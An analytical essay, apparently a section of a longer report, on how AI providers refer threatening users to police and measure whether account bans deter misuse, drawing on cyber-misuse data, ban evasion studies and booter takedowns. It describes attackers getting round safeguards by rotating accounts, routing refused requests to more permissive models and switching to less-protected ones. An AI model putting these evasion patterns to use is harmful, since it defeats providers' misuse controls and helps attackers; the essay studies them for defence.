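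Attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge, where a ban did not remove the danger, are the argument for referring more people. The first objection is that referrals have the same base-rate problem as bans. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a serious attack in the next year after writing about it. Suppose also that the provider's process, including human review, refers 80% of these 50 people and one in a million of everyone else. The provider would then refer 40 attackers and about 500 people who would not have hurt anyone.

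If the provider loosens its criteria so that it refers 90% of the attackers and ten in a million other users, it refers five more attackers and about 4,500 more harmless people, or 900 for each additional attacker.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless police visit is and how much good a justified one does. Let q be the probability that a given user is a real attacker, B the benefit of referring an attacker and C the harm of referring someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm if q·B is greater than (1 − q)·C, which means

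q > C/(B + C).

If preventing an attack is worth 1,000 needless visits and the police always prevent it, q has to be at least about one in 1,000. The extra referrals meet this minimum, since about one in 900 concerns a real attacker. But if the police can prevent only half of the attacks, B is halved and the minimum rises to about one in 500, so the extra referrals fall short. People who agree on the value of a life can therefore still disagree about referrals because they disagree about how often the police can prevent an attack.

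Reports to the police can also harm people the police never visit. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer threatening conversations to the police, Al-Sibai reported that users reacted angrily. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help may stop mentioning them to a chatbot, or move to a model that nobody monitors. The provider then loses both the warning and the chance to direct him to help. Nobody knows how many users have done either. Providers could also use a system built to report planned violence to report political dissent, if a government demanded it.

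A provider can reduce some of these harms with steps short of a police report. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, ChatGPT ebeveyn bildirimlerini şiddet ihlalleri için genişletiyor* reports that OpenAI extended its alerts to parents to cover violations involving violence. The alerts work only if a parent has linked their account to the child's, and they may be dangerous if the parent contributes to the problem. OpenAI also announced in October that it was developing ways to intervene earlier when a user seems fixated on violence.

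If a provider makes referrals, publishing its criteria would let users know what to expect and let outsiders judge its decisions. OpenAI has published a general standard, but Brinsa, a consultant, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without a published threshold for either. One concerned an alleged threat against the company's chief executive.

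CIPPIC, an internet-policy clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Canada needs rules on what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. US law sets a narrower precedent by requiring online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Reviewers can often recognise such material from the file itself, but to assess a threat of violence they have to judge what someone will do. CIPPIC notes that the talks between Solomon and Altman reportedly included having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would take some of the decision away from the company, but outsiders would also see more people's private conversations before anyone had established that they were dangerous.

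## How to tell whether monitoring deters attackers

The number of accounts a provider bans is easy to publish but hard to interpret. Roughly,

bans = people misusing the model × accounts each of them uses × share of those accounts the provider catches.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model over six months, each uses two accounts, and the provider catches a quarter of the accounts. It bans 500. If it bans 1,000 in the next six months, there may be twice as many attackers, or the provider may be catching half of the accounts. The same people may also be using four accounts each because they keep replacing the ones they lose, in which case the bans barely inconvenience them. Anthropic's nearly eightfold rise in bans in early 2026 could reflect any mixture of these causes. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, since attackers may have given up or learned to hide.

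### Stopped, delayed, moved or deterred

A ban stops an operation if the people behind it give up. But they may come back, as the operator of the biology platform did within days, or move to another company's model or one they run themselves, in which case the ban only delays them. Deterrence, by contrast, keeps people who would have misused the model from ever trying, because they fear what they would lose.

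A provider can learn little from its own records about whether an operation has stopped, moved elsewhere or been delayed. In all three cases the provider sees the traffic end, and it can identify a delay only when it recognises the operation's new accounts. Someone who was deterred from the start leaves no record. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user came back to have status reports edited.

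Pushing attackers elsewhere can still be worthwhile if they get less help there. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic found in May 2026 exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so the safeguards did not deter the work. But Anthropic says all of the work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class of models, because its classifiers block such research on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

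### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the most detailed public data on banned attackers. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail on record to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, so the sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed.

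The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. With addition, someone who built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score measures how worrying a case is, so it can rise without any increase in successful attacks.

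The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This increase has at least three possible explanations.

Attackers may have become more dangerous, which is the explanation Guru and colleagues favour. Their evidence is that people increasingly used Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools such as malware fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, so people seem to have used riskier techniques without using a wider range of them. They did not necessarily become more skilled. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled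 only about 20. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a better model could raise it even if people's aims and abilities had not changed.

Detection may also have improved, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching serious offenders, but no better at catching minor ones, the share would have risen from 33.5% to 56% even if the attackers had not changed. Anthropic's safety classifiers also feed into the risk score, so changes to them could have affected both who entered the sample and how they scored.

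The third possibility is that minor offenders left. If 335 of 1,000 accounts score medium or higher and 403 of the 665 low-risk accounts disappear, the 335 make up 56% of those that remain. Bans that deterred the people with the least to gain would have this effect, and the rise would then be a sign of success. Guru and colleagues say the number of attackers is growing, which counts against this explanation, but their text gives only percentages for the two halves. Even if minor offenders did leave Claude, they may have moved to another model.

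The changes in technique modestly favour a real change in what attackers were doing over a change in the mix of accounts in the sample. The highest-risk accounts used techniques for working inside a network much more than others did, so those techniques would become more common if better detection or the departure of minor offenders made these accounts a larger share of the sample. But phishing and preparatory work both became less common. A change in the mix should have had little effect on either, because the highest- and lowest-risk accounts used them about equally often.

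Anthropic could test this more directly by running its March 2025 detectors on traffic from the second half and having reviewers score accounts from both halves without seeing the dates. If the share of serious cases still rose, better detection would not explain the rise. To find out whether minor offenders had left, Anthropic would also need to compare the number of low-risk accounts per million users in each half. But neither test could fully measure deterrence, because everyone in the sample had already tried to misuse Claude.

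### Why Zhipu changed its target

Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable to models it judged less well protected is the clearest published sign that a provider's defences changed an attacker's decision. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges for leading American models to solve. According to Anthropic, after Zhipu gave up on Fable, it collected solutions from another company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

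Anthropic can ban an account whichever Claude model it uses, so Zhipu probably did not switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 to avoid bans. The main difference for Zhipu was how much useful work each model would do. In June, it had rotated through 273 accounts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that it regarded losing accounts as routine.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5. Those classifiers can lead to bans, so accounts may have lasted less time on Fable. Anthropic also does not publish its evidence for Zhipu's motive. Zhipu's project continued with other models, so even in Anthropic's version of events, the safeguards moved the work rather than stopping it.

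The biology platform's developers responded in a similar way. Before releasing a new version, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. They had registered new accounts in response to the bans, but it was Claude's refusals that led them to redesign their product.

### Figures a provider could publish

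A provider could replace the ban count with figures that are closer to what an attacker gains and loses.

| Measure | What it would show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges before a ban | How much help an attacker gets from one account | Harmful requests that no detector recognises |
| Time to ban, from the first harmful use | How long an attacker can rely on an account | Accounts that the provider never catches |
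| Share of banned operators who return within 90 days | Whether bans stop people or only delay them | Returns that the provider does not recognise |
| Replacement cost | What an attacker loses with an account | Fake offers, and testers who are better or worse than real attackers |
| Share of campaigns first found by outsiders | How much the provider's own monitoring misses | Outsiders mostly notice misuse that happens in public |

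The first two measures are best read together, because a quick ban may still come too late against a system as fast as GTG-1002's, and an account that lasts a month may have produced only three harmful answers.

Time to ban is also easy to understate. Suppose 100 accounts start misusing a model on the same day and the provider eventually bans 60 of them. If the 30th ban comes on day 2 and the 50th on day 20, the median time to ban among banned accounts is about two days, but the provider took 20 days to ban half of the harmful accounts. Publishing the first figure instead of the second would make the provider look ten times faster.

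To measure what it costs an attacker to replace a banned account, a provider could pay testers to regain access after a ban, as Clymer and colleagues propose, and repeat the test every few months. Underground account prices are a useful check, but their rise in 2026 may have been due more to demand than to bans. The provider could also track the share of campaigns that outsiders found first, which would reveal misses such as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

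Attackers would read these figures too. If a provider announced that the average account lasts 200 harmful exchanges, an attacker could switch accounts after 150. Publishing ranges some months later, or giving the exact figures only to an auditor, would reduce this problem.

### Who comes back after a ban

The return rate is the hardest of these figures to get right, as a study of Wikipedia shows. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) started with groups of accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had traced to a single operator. In each group, they looked for an account created after another had been banned, and kept the first such pair. They compared the resulting 8,551 pairs with other banned users who had no known second account.

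Users who later came back had been active for a median of 18 days and had made 15 edits before their ban, compared with four hours and three edits for the others. This doesn't establish that quick bans discourage people from returning, because moderators did not choose at random whom to ban quickly. Quick bans may have that effect, perhaps because people have put little into the account by then. But people who are determined enough to return may also be more careful, and so take longer to catch the first time.

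Niverthi and colleagues also trained software to recognise returning users from clues such as usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. It distinguished a banned user's new account from harmless newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. When it matched banned accounts to their predecessors, it nearly always ranked the right account first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 would mean the right account was always first).

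Those results apply only to people whom moderators caught at least twice. Anyone who changed their habits enough to escape notice is missing from the pairs, and some may be in the comparison group of users thought never to have returned. The study cites a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. If an AI provider also identified only 10% and saw 5% of banned operators return, the true return rate would be 50%.

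Wikipedia's vandals are also easier to recognise than many attackers on an AI service, because their edits are public and they often return to the same subjects. An influence operation or a research platform may be recognisable by its continuing project, but when someone wants a single forbidden answer, the question may be the only link between the new account and the earlier one.

### Estimating how many accounts nobody found

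A provider can estimate how many harmful accounts it has missed by checking how many of the accounts flagged by one detector are also flagged by another. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one detector finds 200 harmful accounts, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second detector found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 150 accounts must be 30% of the total:

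N = (200 × 150)/60 = 500.

Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different accounts, which leaves 210 that neither found. Chance alone gives the total a margin of error of about 80.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an account's chance of being on the second list does not depend on whether it is on the first. But both detectors are likely to catch careless attackers and miss careful ones, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. If the detectors specialise, for instance one in malware and the other in romance scams, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. In every row of the table, one detector finds 200 accounts, the other finds 150, and 60 accounts are on both lists.

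| Second detector's chance of finding an account the first one found, compared with one it missed | Harmful accounts in all | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 350 | 60 |
| The same | 500 | 210 |
| Twice as high | 800 | 510 |
| Five times as high | 1,700 | 1,410 |

Investigators cannot tell from the two lists alone which row is right. A third detector built in a different way can help, but adding detectors will not reveal accounts that all of them are bound to miss. False alarms also cause errors. If 50 of the first detector's 200 accounts are innocent and none of those are on the second list, the estimate should be 375, not 500, so investigators need to confirm that accounts belong to attackers before counting them.

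Records from the attackers' side provide a better check. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied "booters", websites that typically charge $10 to $20 a month for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They counted attacks with honeypots, decoys that look like machines booters can exploit, and compared their counts with partial logs from a booter called Webstresser. The honeypots had recorded 97% of three types of attack, but only 33% of all the attacks that probably used the general method they were built to detect, mainly because they caught just 9% of one very common type.

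A second set of similar honeypots would probably have missed many of the same attacks, so comparing the two sets would have been falsely reassuring. If police seized a reseller's server, an AI provider could make a better comparison by checking how many of the reseller's accounts it had already flagged.

### What happened when police closed attack services

Booters are also useful for studying deterrence, because researchers can count attacks whether or not anyone catches the attackers. Collier and colleagues modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and the time of year. For each period of unusually few attacks, they added a term β to the model:

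ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + β.

In the weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, there were roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season alone (β = −0.393, and e^(−0.393) ≈ 0.675).

This design compares what happened with what would probably have happened without the interventions, which counting bans cannot show. But the team first looked for periods when attacks dropped and then matched them to police actions and other events, so the estimates may overstate the interventions' effects. Some of the drops may have had causes nobody identified.

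*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model for two later waves of seizures and checked it against four sources of attack data.

| Intervention | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter marketplace, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
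| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | – |

The two waves covered four times as many domains as the 2018 operation, but their effect did not last any longer. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The drop after the first wave may be partly seasonal, because it began just before Christmas and two of the four data sources also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers.

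Vu and colleagues found that the booters' new websites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never came back. Yet attacks recovered, because new, smaller booters made up the difference. Measuring only the traffic to the seized sites would have made the operation look like a lasting success. An AI provider can make the same mistake if it measures only the traffic from banned accounts.

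The most promising evidence of deterrence comes from a cheaper measure. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Most attackers probably choose victims in their own country, so the United States served as a comparison group. Collier and colleagues conclude that the adverts kept new customers from starting. They doubt that people weighed the risk of punishment, as Becker's model assumes, and think the adverts corrected a widespread belief that using a booter was harmless and practically legal.

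Police have also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters and warned the people who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the later takedowns, argues that customers' fear that the police might run the next site becomes a powerful deterrent. People who rent AI access from underground resellers already have reason to distrust them, since some supply fake models or steal login details.

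These effect sizes do not apply to AI providers. Closing a booter cuts off all of its customers, whereas a ban usually closes one account. The nearest equivalent is to close all of a proxy service's accounts at once. Some operations against booters also included arrests. Many booter customers are teenagers who may not realize they are breaking the law, which is hardly true of a state espionage group or a fraud ring. Outsiders also have no equivalent of a honeypot for counting the misuse of AI models across all providers.

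A provider could still adapt the comparison between countries by introducing a warning, a faster ban or an identity check for a randomly chosen half of its users and applying the same detectors to both halves. It would then compare how many people in each half attempt serious misuse, including first-time offenders. It could not rely on the number of bans, because stricter enforcement would increase bans even if nobody changed their behaviour. The provider would have to assign linked accounts to the same half, or one attacker could appear in both. It would also need help from other providers to find out whether the people who disappeared had given up or moved to another service.
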